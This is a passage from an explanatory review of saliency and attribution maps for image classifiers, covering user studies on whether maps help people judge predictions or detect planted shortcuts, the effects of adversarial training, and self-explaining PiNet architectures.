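The developer therefore needs evidence from a measure that training did not optimise, such as accuracy at a new hospital or the change in predictions when the tag is removed. Checking with a different attribution method gives weaker evidence, but it can show that training improved only one kind of explanation. For example, ART made a ResNet-50's gradient maps much better at locating birds but did not improve its class activation maps.

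### Whether better maps help people

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested whether people benefit from a faithful map. In a randomised trial, 1,058 people guessed ages from photographs of faces. Those who saw a prediction saw one from the same accurate network. The accompanying map was either the network's own IG map, a map from a second network trained to use the background as a shortcut, or random blobs near the edge of the picture.

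| Help given | Average error, years |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and the network's own map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and the map from the second network | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI introduced as "Pat" | 8.0 |

The differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant, and bad maps didn't significantly reduce trust, measured by how close people's guesses were to the prediction. The trial had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit from good maps. People rated the random explanations 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, and the genuine ones 5.37. If people hardly distinguish a genuine map from random blobs, making the genuine one more stable probably won't help them much.

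In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 members of the public judged whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third wrongly, and an adversarial attack had caused it to mislabel the rest. One of the explanation methods, extremal perturbation, searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence.

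| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map from a separate object detector | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The object detector's map contains no information about the ResNet, yet it worked about as well as Grad-CAM. The similar images helped most on ImageNet, but on dog breeds both they and the extremal perturbation maps made people significantly less accurate.

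The maps do better when we count only natural photographs and weight them by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, people's accuracy then rises from 84.79% with the network's confidence alone to as much as 88.77% with a heat map. Part of this gain may come from the effect in the 100-prediction example, since Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made people more likely to accept the network's label. This raises accuracy when most labels are correct, but lowers it in the mixture where two thirds are wrong.

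It is unclear whether robust training would change these results. Nguyen and colleagues left plain gradients, IG and SHAP out of the main experiment because a pilot study had found their maps too noisy to be useful. Adversarial training makes these maps clearer, so it might make them useful. It seems less likely to help Grad-CAM, because Nourelahi and colleagues found that the maps of robust networks were no better at locating objects.

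Better agreement with human annotations may not help either. Nguyen and colleagues correlated people's accuracy with how well each map matched a hand-drawn box around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the others were negligible.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, found that saliency maps helped people anticipate a classifier's mistakes better than example images did. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes several in which explanations made people more accurate, especially explanations that highlighted words in a text, and others in which explanations had no effect.

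Sayres and colleagues gave IG heat maps to ophthalmologists grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. According to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, the doctors were more accurate with predictions and maps than with predictions alone or no assistance. But assistance made the doctors less accurate for patients without the disease. One possible reason is that a heat map highlights something even on a healthy scan.

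### Catching the network's mistakes

Finding an unknown shortcut is a harder test and closer to what a reviewer of a medical system has to do. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5 on whether they would recommend them for use. About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some classifiers relied on a shortcut that the researchers had planted, and only one of the two groups of participants knew that this was possible.

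Without explanations, the uninformed group gave sound and defective classifiers the same median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, they gave the sound ones 4 and the defective ones 3. The maps helped, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so people still weren't rejecting the defective classifiers. Informed participants with SmoothGrad also gave them 3. Only informed participants using TCAV, which tests how much a network depends on concepts the user chooses, rated them as low as 2.

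Maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For networks that relied on the tag, the similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.67 across gradients, SmoothGrad and IG. For networks that didn't rely on it, the range was 0.41 to 0.56. A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag. Repeating this measurement with robustly trained networks would show whether their clearer maps make the distinction easier. (*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts.)

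Explanations can also make people more confident in wrong answers. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), people were fairly confident in correct outputs however much the model explained, but more explanation tended to increase their confidence in wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar problem with language models. People who were unsure whether they could solve a problem were the most likely to accept a wrong answer that came with a short explanation of how it was reached. Explanations both for and against the answer reduced this false trust.

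Explanations don't always make users trust a model more. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations never increased reported trust, and nonsensical ones reduced it for the 76% classifier. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), the share of people who believed a model had learned the correct rule rose from 35% to 65% when its explanations gradually settled on that rule. People do respond to consistency, so consistent explanations are useful if they are faithful to the model but dangerous otherwise.

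Alignment may make mistakes harder to spot. Nguyen and colleagues note that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. If a network mistakes one breed of dog for another, its map covers a dog either way. A training loss that concentrates every map on the object makes the maps for right and wrong answers more alike, so they are less useful for telling the two apart. Such maps can still reveal a network that relies on the background, but many mistakes have other causes.

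### The best case for alignment

The strongest reasons to train on attributions hold even if no one looks at the maps. The R4 experiments showed that masks from human annotators can make a network more accurate on images without the shortcut. Several attribution losses also make predictions harder to attack. A hospital can measure both benefits directly, and they give it good grounds to trust the network.

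A reviewer may also find a robust network easier to examine. It is hard to choose an experiment from a thousand scattered pixels, but if the map highlights a clear patch over the collarbone, the reviewer can cover the collarbone and see whether the diagnosis changes. The reviewer then needs the map only to choose a useful test, and the network's response provides the evidence. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) takes a similar approach, using features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to describe when another network fails. Its user studies supported the view that people can interpret these features, although the network under inspection may not use the same ones.

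Adversarial training can make a network much less accurate. In Nourelahi and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 56.25% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 76.15% for the ordinary one. Most users gain too little from clearer explanations to justify such a loss of accuracy, unless they expect attacks.

Clear maps may also encourage people to think that the network classifies images as they do, which Folke and colleagues had already found people tend to assume. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested this assumption on four robust ImageNet classifiers, using 1,008 generated images on which pairs of these classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two competing labels. On images where two other models disagreed, each classifier predicted people's choices better than chance, but less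 well than the majority view of other participants did. The same was true of 17 other robust models. These results show that a robust network can confidently classify an image differently from people, but not how often this happens with ordinary photographs, because the images were chosen to provoke disagreement.

### Making the explanation produce the prediction

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, aim for "explanatory alignment", in which a network's explanation determines its prediction. Unlike attribution alignment, this depends on the network's architecture rather than an added loss. Under their definition, the network must produce the attributions itself, combine them into the prediction by a simple operation, and apply them to features that people can interpret.

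Their networks, called PiNets, compute

$$\hat y = a + \sum_i \pi_i(x)\,z_i$$

where $z_i$ are interpretable features, such as pixel values, and $\pi_i(x)$ are coefficients that a neural network computes afresh for every input. If the pixels are (0.2, 1, 0.5), the coefficients (0, 3, −1) and $a = -1$, the score is −1 + 0 + 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. The coefficients are the explanation, and anyone can check the sum.

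The last step is therefore transparent, but the calculation of the coefficients is as opaque as in any other network. In a variant that sets every $z_i$ to 1, a network could put its whole score into the coefficient for one corner pixel and set the others to zero. That coefficient would determine the prediction without explaining it. Lobet and Chiaromonte saw a similar problem when they trained a PiNet with a very simple final stage to detect triangles in synthetic pictures. It classified the pictures accurately, but its maps located the triangles little better than chance.

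A final stage that preserves the layout of the picture gave much better maps, and training on correct maps for 25 pictures, 3% of the training set, improved them substantially. A PiNet trained only on the total flooded area in each satellite image estimated that area with an average error of 1,110 pixels, compared with 2,582 for a similar network trained on pixel-by-pixel flood maps, though the PiNet's maps outlined the water less accurately.

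The coefficients also don't show what happens when a feature changes, which is Bilodeau's question. If a single pixel $x$ has the coefficient $1/x$, the score is $(1/x)\,x = 1$ for every $x$ above zero. At $x = 0.5$ the coefficient is 2, which looks like strong evidence, but changing the pixel to another positive value doesn't change the score, because the coefficient changes too.

A shortcut can survive in the same way. Suppose that the coefficient for the lungs is 4 when a hospital tag is present and −4 when it is absent, while the coefficient for the tag is always zero. The map highlights only the lungs, but the tag still decides the diagnosis. A check by Lobet and Chiaromonte would catch this. They multiply the image by its coefficients, which removes every part with a coefficient of zero, and run the network again. Without the tag, the coefficient for the lungs would change sign. They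 also penalise such changes during training, which made accuracy much steadier when the network saw only the filtered images.

This is robustness to missing context, not to a deliberate attack. Lobet and Chiaromonte leave adversarial training of PiNets to future work, and they evaluate the maps on image classification and segmentation, not on whether people make better decisions with them. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) tested a different kind of self-explaining classifier with people, who judged whether its labels were correct, and reported the improvement stated in its title. Running the same experiment on PiNets, with right and wrong predictions scored separately, would show whether a map that determines the prediction also helps people decide when to believe that prediction.
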